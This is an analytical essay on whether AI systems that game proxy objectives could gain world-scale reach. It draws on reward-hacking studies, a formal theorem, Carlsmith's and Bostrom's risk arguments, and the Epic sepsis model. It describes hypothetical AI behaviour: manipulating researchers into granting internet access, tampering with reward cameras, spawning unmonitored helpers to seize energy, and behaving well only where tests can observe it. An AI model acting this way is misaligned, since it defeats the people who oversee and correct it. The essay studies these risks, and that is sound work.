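# Would AI systems that game their objectives have world-scale reach?

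## What is the premise, and why does the argument need it?

People who build an AI system usually want something they can't measure directly, such as useful answers or a well-run warehouse. They therefore train or instruct the system to raise a proxy they can count, such as users' ratings or the number of parcels that leave on time. Proxy gaming, also known as specification gaming or reward hacking, happens when a system raises the proxy without achieving the intended goal, or while undermining that goal.

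Some researchers argue that proxy gaming could end in catastrophe once AI systems become capable enough. The argument assumes both that the proxy objectives will be flawed and that systems with flawed proxies will have, or will obtain, the means to affect civilisation as a whole. One can accept everything known about proxy gaming and still doubt the second assumption.

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent (a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal) playing a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They trained it by reinforcement learning, a method that makes actions more likely when they have led to reward. Human players try to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round it. The researchers had assumed that the score would measure racing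 well enough. The trained agent found a lagoon where three targets reappear after being hit. It circled there, knocking over the targets each time they came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Clark and Amodei call this "harmless and amusing" in a video game. It was harmless because the agent could only steer a simulated boat, so the fires and collisions damaged nothing outside the program. Neither a good objective nor a lack of skill prevented harm, since the objective was badly wrong and the agent outscored people. A more skilful agent with the same controls would have collected more points and done no more harm, provided that it stayed inside the game.

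### The argument in steps

The route from gaming to catastrophe runs as follows.

1. Designers give a system a proxy that in some situations comes apart from what they want.
2. The system games the proxy in those situations.
3. The gaming does large harm.
4. The harm, from one system or from many, grows into a catastrophe for humanity.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a general reason to expect steps 1 and 2. A proxy correlates with the intended behaviour, but strong optimisation of the proxy can break the correlation. In one of his examples, a system trained on human feedback to grasp an object learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to the human to be grasping it. People respond to proxies in much the same way. Railway builders who are paid by the mile, for example, have a reason to lay unnecessary track. The problem is hard to design out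 because advanced systems are useful largely for finding solutions that no person would think of. Carlsmith grants that such faults are generally easy to fix in fairly weak systems that handle a limited range of inputs.

Steps 1 and 2 are true of the boat, but step 3 is not. The first two steps don't concern the world outside the game, while step 3 requires that a system's actions affect something people depend on, and step 4 requires that they affect a great deal of it. So the argument also needs the premise that systems that game their proxies will have world-scale reach, meaning the ability to seriously harm a large share of humanity or the systems on which it depends. Without that premise, the conclusion would not follow even if engineers observed proxy gaming every day in every product on the market.

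The premise makes the conclusion possible but far from certain. A system that controls a great deal may game its proxy harmlessly, for instance by writing a false figure into its own report, and people may notice harmful gaming in time to stop it. A system's reach sets the maximum harm a flawed objective can do, but the actual harm depends on the flaw and on who is watching.

An AI system could have world-scale reach without being able to cause human extinction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, collected published scenarios in which people lose control of AI. They plotted twelve of them by severity and by how hard the harm would be to interrupt. Four were as severe and permanent as human extinction. In the other eight, people could eventually contain the damage, perhaps with great effort and expense.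 Many of these eight would still "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", a phrase that Stix and colleagues take from United States law. The premise covers only harm that is at least this severe, and some of the eight fall short of it. In one example, an AI system escalates a military conflict into mutual bombing, which might devastate the countries involved without affecting the whole of the world's population.

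### What a system can do and what it may do

The word "powerful", applied to AI, tends to cover several properties that the argument has to keep separate. The most useful term for this is "affordance", from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, also from Apollo Research. An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is available to a system, such as internet access, a bank account or control of a valve.

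Capability is a different property, and Sharkey and colleagues divide it into three kinds according to how it depends on affordances. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. A model in cold storage may be absolutely capable of holding a conversation, but it has no contextual capability to do so until someone loads and runs it. Reachable capabilities include whatever the system could do after using its present affordances to obtain others. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, and so can find a calculator.

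On this account, absolute capability and affordances can vary independently, and Sharkey and colleagues hold that the need for auditing rises with either. The boat had some capability and almost no affordances. But the two become less independent as systems become very capable. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal that researchers use to talk to it. If it is capable enough, it might manipulate them into giving it internet access. Carlsmith makes a similar point with a contractor called Bob, who cares only about his own money. Hiring Bob is safe enough if he has no access to the company's bank account, but if he is good at hacking, withholding access may not work.

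Permission is what a system is authorised to do with its affordances. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can open and read a social media site but is not allowed to publish posts. A system can also have permission to post but no connection to the site. Permission is a rule, so it restrains a system that games its proxy only if the system complies or if something else, such as a password or a person, enforces it.

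Autonomy is how long and how consequentially a system acts without a person approving its steps. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) notes that the field has no standard way to measure it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as the designer's decision. The paper holds an agent's model, tools and computer fixed and varies only the user's role, from operating the agent at every step to observing it with little involvement. Most evaluations of autonomy nevertheless rely on capability tests, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Such tests can mislead anyone weighing the premise, because showing that a model can work alone for a day is not evidence that anyone allows it to.

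Organisations already draw these distinctions for their own staff. A competent employee may still need approval before spending money. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, applies the same idea to AI agents. Reviewers rate what an agent is technically able to do, which sets an upper limit, and then decide separately how much it may do unsupervised. A very capable agent can therefore be closely supervised even when a simple one is left to do a narrow task on its own.

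What an affordance lets a system affect also matters. Stix and colleagues contrast two military AI systems, one that transliterates archival documents and one that takes part in targeting. A malfunction in the first would be much less serious.

### Three kinds of reach

The premise could come true in three ways. The first is granted reach, which people deliberately give a system, as when a government connects it to the controls of a power grid. Somebody has to decide to do this, and that decision is an obvious point at which to apply tests, licences and liability.

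Acquired reach is reach that a system obtains beyond what people gave it. For example, the system might talk the researchers at the terminal into opening an internet connection. Stix and colleagues allow for a system gaining access either through people or independently. Carlsmith uses the term "unintentional deployment" for a system that breaks out of a training environment and gains influence in the world although nobody released it. Whether refusing to grant such a system access actually limits its reach depends on how good the security is.

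Accumulated reach is reach that many limited systems have together, though none has it alone. Carlsmith compares deploying a risky system to emitting carbon. One choice may add little to the danger, but the total can still be catastrophic "even if no single system or deployment event is the cause". An approval process that examines systems one at a time could therefore approve them all and miss the combined danger.

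The premise requires only one of granted, acquired or accumulated reach to occur on a sufficient scale, so anyone who denies it has to argue against all three. Proof that no government would hand its power grid to an untested system would rule out one form of granted reach, but not acquired or accumulated reach. Evidence for the premise is just as specific. An AI system breaking out of a test computer is evidence about acquired reach, but not about what hospitals or banks will willingly hand over.

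### The premise in earlier arguments

Carlsmith states the matter openly. His argument concerns the period up to 2070 and has six premises:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would bring about.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
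3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, yet look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, because of problems with their objectives.
5. This power-seeking will scale, in aggregate, to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

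Carlsmith divides reach into separate claims about deployment, high-impact action and scaling, and a reader can accept one and reject the next. He suggests a "high-impact" threshold of more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars, which the systems may cause collectively. He puts the direct cost to Boeing of the 737 MAX crashes at about $20 billion, a fiftieth of that threshold. Trillion-dollar damage could still leave people in charge of their affairs, so the argument also needs the scaling premise, and Carlsmith warns that the move from seeking power to getting it is "non-trivial".

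He also seriously considers why anyone would deploy a system that will misbehave. If designers cannot give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, he expects that they will struggle to make profitable robots and that the robots will kill few cats. He worries more about systems that prove useful in testing and then meet inputs that the tests did not cover.

Carlsmith's argument, however, is about power-seeking, and proxy gaming does not always involve it. The boat sought no power. A system that people have already given reach could do great harm by gaming its proxy with the controls it has, without trying to get more. The argument from gaming is therefore broader than Carlsmith's in one respect, because it does not require power-seeking if people supply the reach.

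The most famous illustration of a flawed objective assumes that the AI has world-scale reach. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagines that well-meaning programmers mistakenly build a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The example relies on Bostrom's earlier supposition that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rivals and be able to bring about almost any outcome. His reasons are its superior planning and the technologies it could develop, and he adds that even a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer with a text interface might persuade its handlers to release it.

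In this report's terms, that is acquired reach on an unlimited scale, and Bostrom derives it from superintelligence. The story vividly shows what a system with a bad goal would do with such reach, but it isn't evidence that a system short of superintelligence would get it. The story also doesn't address the reply, from Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology, that a system that took instructions so literally would fail at small tasks before anyone trusted it with large ones.

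### One objective in three jobs

A hypothetical grocery chain shows that what an AI system is scored on is a separate question from how far its reach extends. The chain scores an agent on the share of shelf places that are full at closing time. The managers want customers to find fresh food they can afford, but the agent can score well by stocking products that nobody buys, because those keep their places full indefinitely.

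At first the agent only recommends orders, and a store manager decides what to buy. This is the second of Zheng and colleagues' five levels of allowed autonomy, at which an agent advises and people carry out every action. If the agent gamed its objective, its list would lean towards tinned goods that sell slowly. Zheng and colleagues point out that bad advice can still lead to bad decisions. A tired manager might approve the list for a week or two, but somebody would question the orders once the storeroom filled with tins.

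Next the chain gives the agent a budget for one store and lets it place orders. People now set the goal and the limits in advance and no longer approve each purchase, which corresponds to the fourth level. Zheng and colleagues expect failures here to come more often from errors in design or specification than from errors in execution, and a flawed proxy is an error in specification. The agent might carry out its task flawlessly by dropping bread and milk, which leave gaps on the shelves every afternoon, and spending the money on products that stay there longer. The harm is real but limited, because the agent can spend only its budget and customers can still buy milk at the shop across the road.

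Finally, at the fifth level, delegated authority, a government puts the agent in charge of the country's food purchasing, with authority over import contracts and reserves, under policies fixed beforehand. The agent is still scored on the share of shelf places that are full. Food that households dislike or cannot afford stays on the shelf, so the score can rise while people go hungry. Households cannot shop elsewhere, because every shop depends on the same purchaser. If suppliers have sold the missing grain to other buyers and the next harvest is months away, officials who notice the problem cannot fix it just by reversing the agent's orders.

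The objective is the same in the first job and the last, and in principle the software could be too. In practice a government would want a more capable system for the larger job, and greater capability might make the gaming rarer or only harder to see. A single example chosen to make a point cannot show that having more options makes a flawed objective worse in general. There are formal results on that question, about larger sets of actions.

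Even the national purchaser would probably fall short of world-scale reach. A famine in one country of average size would be a disaster, but it would not set back civilisation globally. To have that effect, the agent would have to serve a very populous country or a major food exporter, or use its contracts and credentials to gain control of supplies it was not assigned to manage. Alternatively, forty governments might buy the same agent, score it on full shelves, and bid in the same grain markets.

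## Does a wider range of actions make a flawed objective more harmful?

The grocery agent does more harm with each larger job, but one invented example doesn't show that this happens in general. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about when a system that pursues an incomplete objective must eventually leave people worse off than before it started. The theorem applies to a world with limited resources, in which people value many things and the objective includes only some of them.

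### The theorem

In the model, a person and a robot stand for any designer and any AI agent. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that the person values. The person's utility U(s), which measures how good the state is for them, rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, which the model represents with the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with each attribute, so once the resources are fully in use, the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.

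The person cannot list everything they care about, so they give the robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step and, in the long run, raises the proxy as high as possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The designers' utility rises at first because the initial ranking did little for revenue or engagement quality. It then levels off and drops quickly while the proxy keeps rising. Choosing a different pair of attributes for the proxy only delays the loss.

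The theorem assumes that, for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, meaning that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. Under this assumption, for any level u, any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes, and any omitted attribute k, there is a threshold B such that, if the floor of k lies below B, pursuing the proxy to its limit brings U down to u or lower. Conversely, without compactness, there is at least one incomplete proxy that the robot could push to its limit without such a loss.

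The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy among all possible states with utility of at least u. (Compactness guarantees that there is one.) As long as the omitted attribute k is above its floor, the robot can lower k slightly to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy than any state with utility of at least u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy must therefore eventually push utility below u, whatever search method it uses.

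### Where real systems differ from the robot

Only the resource constraint limits which states of the world the robot can bring about. The model leaves out practical limits such as budgets and passwords. Complete reach is therefore an assumption of the model, so the theorem is not evidence that real systems will have it. The theorem adds to the argument from proxy gaming by giving a reason to expect serious harm if they do.

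The size of the harm depends on the floors. U can fall arbitrarily low only if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, and for any actual floor the guaranteed loss may be tolerable. Limits on access can act as floors. For example, if a recommendation system can reorder posts but cannot remove them, users who search for an unpopular post will still find it.

Compactness can also fail to guarantee a loss. If utility were a + b, with a + b at most 100, the robot could turn all of b into a and the person would lose nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough to rule this out, given some technical conditions. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility added by a little more of it, relative to the resources used, and they require this ratio to shrink towards zero as the attribute grows. That seems realistic for much of what people value, since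 a tenth loaf of bread matters less to a household than the first. The assumption that attributes always compete is more doubtful. A farm that ruins its soil soon has smaller harvests, so an agent scored on harvests over twenty years has a reason to look after the soil even if the score leaves it out.

The model also assumes that the robot pursues one fixed proxy forever, whereas people revise objectives and switch systems off. In a second version, the person can do either at regular intervals. If the robot may destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. But utility rises if the robot wastes nothing and the person always puts the attributes with the highest sensitivity into the proxy, provided that the robot does not change the world too much between checks and leaves the person able to change the proxy. A shop's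 ordering agent might change little enough between checks, but a national food-purchasing agent that signs contracts for a whole season's grain in an afternoon would not.

In this model, a robot that left every omitted attribute unchanged would do no harm. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the score would be an equal gain in utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that such a robot would be hard to build, because the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and unknown. Restricting an agent's access is a cruder way to protect those attributes, but it doesn't require anyone to list them all. An agent that cannot open a reservoir's valves cannot drain it through them, even if its designers left the water level out of its objective. It can still damage omitted attributes through its remaining actions, as the grocery agent did using only purchase orders.

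### A worked case

A numerical example illustrates the effect of limited access. Suppose people value two things, in amounts a and b, and the true value of the outcome is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm rises more slowly as an amount grows and falls without limit as the amount approaches zero. The two amounts must add to 100, and each starts at 50. The system's proxy is a alone, so the system converts as much of b into a as its access allows.

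| Share of b the system can move | a | b | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 10% | 55 | 45 | 7.81 |
| 90% | 95 | 5 | 6.16 |
| 99.9% | 99.95 | 0.05 | 1.61 |

(A logarithm exists only for positive amounts, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define utility for negative ones as well. The case therefore illustrates their theorem without strictly being an instance of it.)

The rows differ only in the system's access. The objective is equally wrong in each, and the system pursues it equally well. If the system can move a share f of b, it ends with a = 50(1 + f) and b = 50(1 − f). The true value is then ln 2500 + ln(1 − f²), and the loss is −ln(1 − f²). For small shares this is close to f², so a system that can move a tenth of b causes a loss of about a hundredth of a point. As f approaches 1, the loss grows without limit.

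Reach therefore limits the damage. However skilful it is, a system that can reach only a tenth of b cannot harm people by more than 0.01. But the limit loosens quickly as reach approaches 100 percent. When reach goes from 90 to 99.9 percent, a manager who watched only the proxy would see it improve by about 5 percent, from 95 to 99.95. That last step does more than two and a half times as much harm to people as all the earlier moves together. Once b is down to 5, one more unit of b would be worth nineteen times as much to them as one more unit of a.

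Starting a and b at 50 each makes the system look worse than it might be, because an even split is the best possible outcome and any change lowers the true value. If a had started at 20 and b at 80, the true value would have been 7.38, and a system able to move 30 units from b to a would have raised it to 7.82. Moving 60 units would have brought it back to 7.38, leaving people no worse off than before. Moving 72 units, or 90 percent of b, would have lowered it to 6.60. An organisation in that position has a good reason to widen a system's access, but if it sees only the proxy, it has no obvious sign of when to stop.

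Giving a system more actions doesn't always make things worse. A customer-service agent might be scored on how few complaints are still open at midnight. If it can only send messages, it might mark every complaint as resolved after a stock reply, and some customers would reopen theirs. If it can also issue refunds, it could settle complaints so that they stay closed, which helps both the score and the customers. If it can delete complaints, it could empty the queue in a minute without resolving any of them. Adding actions never lowers the highest score the system can reach or the worst harm it can cause. But when the system pursues the highest score, people may end up better or worse off than before, depending on which action was added.

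In the worked case, the loss also depends on how fast a system acts and on how many systems act together. Suppose somebody checks the even split once a week. A system that moves one unit of b a day causes a loss of about 0.02 by the first check, while one that moves 45 units on the first day causes a loss of 1.66. Now suppose that nine systems each have access to a different tenth of b. Each would cause a loss of 0.01 on its own, but together they move 90 percent of b and cause a loss of 1.66, about eighteen times the sum of their separate losses.

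Real harms may not follow a smooth curve like this one. If the stock were a country's grain, moving a tenth of it might leave most households slightly short and the poorest with nothing. A single number for the whole country would not show this difference.

### Experiments in simulated worlds

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for similar effects in agents they trained by reinforcement learning in four simulations. Depending on the simulation, an agent drives some of the cars on a highway, sets the level of social-distancing rules during the COVID-19 epidemic for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or plays Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river.

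Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for these tasks. Some gave too little weight to something that mattered, such as abrupt acceleration. Others replaced one measure with another, such as average commute time with the cars' average speed, and one measured speed only near the point where cars merge. They trained each agent on a proxy and then scored it on the "true reward", their own formula for what the designers wanted.

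In one test, Pan and colleagues varied the range of actions open to the highway agent, which controls a car's acceleration. They rounded the acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size, ε, so a large ε gave the car only a few settings and a small one allowed fine adjustments. They kept the size of the agent's neural network the same. Finer control lowered the true reward and left the proxy roughly constant. This supports the view that more options can make a flawed objective more harmful, though it does not quite match the theorem, because the theorem's robot damages what people value in order to raise its score, while the highway agent did more harm with almost no gain in score.

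The experiments are better known for sudden drops in the true reward, which Pan and colleagues call phase transitions. These came from a different test, which varied the size of the network by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand and kept the available actions the same. In the clearest case, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway, and its proxy is average speed. Small networks let the car merge, which slows the other cars a little. Networks above a certain size keep it stopped on the slip road. This raises the average speed because the many cars on the highway go faster, but it also lengthens the average commute because the stopped car's passengers never arrive.

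The true reward fell as networks grew for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. It did not fall for the other four, which included a version of Riverraid where the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better there, so they survived longer and also earned more points. Gaming occurred even though the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in nearly every case, so poor correlation does not explain the bad results.

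The small and large networks had the same controls, so a small network could also have stopped the car. The sudden drops are therefore evidence about capability, not access. They still matter for setting access limits, because controls that are harmless with one model may become harmful after an upgrade. This is a problem for any approval process that relies on a system's past behaviour.

How much harm these agents did depends partly on how the researchers defined the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their true reward fell because it also included a political penalty for imposing rules before the public could see much illness. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This lowered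 their true reward, which was based on the cost of treatment, though a patient with generous insurance might well prefer the larger network.

Small simulations like these leave most of the question about reach unanswered. Pan and colleagues tested more precise steering in one environment, which is a modest extra freedom compared with a bank account or an internet connection. Their agents could not affect anything outside the simulation, and no simulated official became suspicious and took away their controls. Each agent also learned a single narrow task, whereas organisations now give language models general tools and instructions in ordinary English. The results show that a wider range of actions can make a flawed objective more harmful, but they provide no estimate of how much more harmful it would be for an agent that can write software or sign contracts.

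A closer test would change only a language model's tools or permissions, keeping the model and its objective the same. It would need to record both how often the model gamed the objective and how much damage each instance did, because one could fall while the other rose. For example, a model with no calculator may make up a figure that it would otherwise have worked out. Giving it more tools might reduce the number of false answers but make the worst one more harmful.

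### The assumption of a rich action space

The bound in the worked case holds only if the system's access stays where people set it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would have a reason to change that access. Unlike the theorem, their argument assumes that the objective leaves nothing out and that the operators give high rewards only when they are satisfied. But the agent has to work out from the rewards what satisfied the operators, and no observation can rule out that it was the sending of the reward itself.

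In an article on The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the idea with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The agent receives the number through a camera and tries to maximise it. All its past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded. An agent with no strong built-in preference between these two explanations would test them if it could do so without risking much reward. It could put a piece of paper showing a 1 between the box and the camera. The reward would match the paper, and from then on the agent would try to maximise the number the camera records.

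Up to this point the agent needs very little access, only the means to move a piece of paper. The harm is also small, because the agent just looks at a number instead of doing useful work, and the operators can take the paper away.

The agent's goal is to keep the camera seeing a 1 forever, and it can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering people. The result would be catastrophic because the agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth. Cohen and Hutter make this conclusion conditional on the assumptions that an agent can gain that much power and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat people in a direct contest.

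The first of these assumptions concerns the range of actions. According to a summary in Towards AI, *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, the paper assumes that an agent with "a rich enough action space" can probably achieve something unless some theoretical argument could rule it out. Without this assumption, an agent that can reach its camera may still tamper with it and leave its owners with a broken product, but there would be no reason to expect it to take over the energy supply and cause human extinction. If the agent could not even get between the box and the camera, the two explanations would lead to the same behaviour and the fault would never show.

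The dispute is therefore about how rich an agent's set of actions must be, and Cohen and colleagues set a low threshold. In a passage that Towards AI quotes, they claim that an internet connection would be enough. They argue that an agent with one could set up countless helpers that nobody notices or monitors, and that one helper could buy, steal or build a robot to replace the operator and give the agent high rewards. In the worked case, this would mean that a system with access to a hundredth of b could obtain the rest by itself.

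This is a claim that a suitable course of action exists. It is hard to refute for an agent of unlimited skill, but we can learn little from it about any particular system, which would have to find that course of action and carry it out despite obstacles from banks, network administrators and other people's software. The argument fills that gap by assuming the system would win a contest with humans, which is an assumption about capability. If both assumptions hold, the bound in the worked case doesn't matter, because any access eventually becomes complete access. If they don't, the harm from a flawed objective depends mainly on what access people choose to give the system.

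## Would testing and gatekeeping keep gaming systems out of consequential roles?

People seldom give a machine control of anything important before testing it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but expect AI to spread slowly through work where errors have serious consequences. They think organisations will notice a system's bad behaviour in minor jobs long before they trust it with major ones. If they are right, proxy gaming will be rare where it could do great harm, though it may be common in products that matter little.

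### Why important work changes slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention is developing new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is developing products that use those methods. Adoption is when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the broader social process through which adoption grows. For example, a laboratory could release a better model in a day, but a software company would still have to use it to build an agent that orders groceries, and supermarkets would have to decide to buy the agent. Before such agents ordered much of a country's food, the grocery trade might also have to rewrite its contracts with suppliers and retrain its managers.

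Electricity took decades to pass through these stages. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganised the work.

AI spreads even more slowly where errors have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on an earlier list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these tools use decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression, and none uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. They argue that a major reason is that developers find it hard to foresee every situation a complex model will encounter. Regulators reinforce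 this caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices.

Self-driving cars show a similar limit. AlphaZero, a program that trained by playing against itself, learned chess in hours. Self-driving cars also improve through a repeated cycle of driving and collecting data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round.

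### Access that a system has to earn

Slow diffusion gives people time to watch a system at work. In a simpler version of Bostrom's paperclip story, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine asking a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took the request literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. A system has to perform reliably in less critical work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology".

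They also discuss the boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon for points, and agree that reinforcement learning is notorious for such results when it optimises a single objective over a long period. But they expect agents of this design to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real-world settings. A delivery company, for example, would not use a van that circled a car park instead of making deliveries.

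Market pressure should also help. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture, deployed its cars conservatively and had the best safety outcomes. Cruise deployed more aggressively and had worse outcomes. It lost its licence, fell behind Waymo and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe poor safety contributed to the failures at Cruise and Uber. Tesla was also aggressive, but they leave open how much this will hurt the company. More generally, they predict that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using.

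As an argument against granted reach, this comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Organisations give a system consequential access only after it has performed reliably in less consequential work.
2. A system that would game its objective in the consequential role will also do so, visibly, in the lesser one.
3. Organisations that see gaming will fix or withdraw the system, because customers, courts and regulators punish those that don't.
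4. The system in the consequential role remains the one that people tested.

Therefore, systems that game their objectives will not hold consequential roles for long.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't put the argument in this form, and they offer their view as the median outcome, not a certainty. They also exclude military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. The argument can still hold with some exceptions, since a gaming system in one careless firm would fall far short of world-scale reach. But it has to be most reliable for the roles with the greatest reach.

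### A test is also a proxy

Anyone who approves an AI system wants to know how it will behave in its new job, but they can only measure how it behaved in a trial or an earlier job. That measurement is a proxy, so a system can pass and still behave badly in the new job.

Testing may miss harmful gaming if it is rare. Suppose a system games its objective harmfully in one case in 10,000, and an organisation tests it on 1,000 typical cases. The system has about a 90 percent chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing without a single harmful case. Over a million cases in use, it would do harm about a hundred times. The organisation would need about 30,000 test cases for a 95 percent chance of seeing the problem at least once, and somebody would still have to recognise it.

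That calculation assumes that the trial resembles the job, which it may not if the job comes with new powers. Suppose a company scores an agent on the share of invoices it pays by their due dates. For a year the agent prepares payments for a clerk, and its record is spotless. The company then lets it edit the supplier records, which include the due dates, so the agent can now raise its score by changing the dates. The first year could not have shown whether it would do this, because it had no way to. A much better test would have been to give the agent the wider powers in a copy of the accounts with invented suppliers, provided that the copy included whatever the agent might exploit in the real accounts.

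Redesigning a system after it fails a test doesn't necessarily remove the fault either. The paperclip robot's owners know that it steals because somebody saw it. If they keep altering it until nobody catches it stealing, they may end up with an honest robot or with one that steals only where the shop has no cameras, and either would pass the test. The paperclip argument is strongest for a machine so literal that it misbehaves everywhere, and weaker for one that behaves sensibly except in the few situations where it would gain by gaming its objective.

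Testing is still useful. A driving examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour, yet licensing keeps many dangerous drivers off the road. But the harm from a test's errors depends partly on how far they spread. A bad driver who passes endangers the people nearby, whereas if a faulty model passes, hundreds of organisations may start using it at once.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treated early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, meant to help staff act sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the model as a tool that looked accurate in its developer's tests but did far worse in hospitals. They see such failures as one reason AI spreads slowly in medicine, but this model had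 spread to hundreds of hospitals before outside researchers published a test of it.

The model's problems began with its data. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who later tested the model, explains in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified past cases of sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic then dated the onset of each case to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model's roughly 50 inputs included medication orders, according to *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, an interview in Healthcare IT News. An order for antibiotics predicts sepsis well because doctors prescribe them when they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor call this input "a feature from the future". In a working hospital, the order does appear in the patient's record, but too late to warn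 the doctor who wrote it.

Epic's measure of accuracy was therefore a poor proxy for what hospitals wanted, which was a warning before their staff recognised the illness. Epic measured how well the scores matched cases that staff had recognised, so a model could do well by tracking doctors' suspicions.

Later research suggests that Epic's model did just that. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults at the university's hospitals. The researchers measured how often the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The model was right 87 percent of the time with scores from the whole hospital stay, 62 percent with scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53 percent with scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture,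 a test for infection. The 87 percent result was high even though the model gave little of the early warning that the result was supposed to reflect. This is proxy gaming only in a minimal sense, because the model had no plans and took no actions beyond raising alerts.

The first independent validation came in 2021, about three years after the release. By then, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using the model, according to Epic's count in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays, excluding scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The model ranked patients correctly 63 percent of the time, while Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent. It missed 1,709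 of 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67 percent, although it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also added little to what doctors already knew, since it identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

The researchers, quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, attribute the model's spread to "loose federal regulations" and to how easily hospitals could switch it on within their existing record software. This suggests that gatekeeping is not strict, at least for software that only advises.

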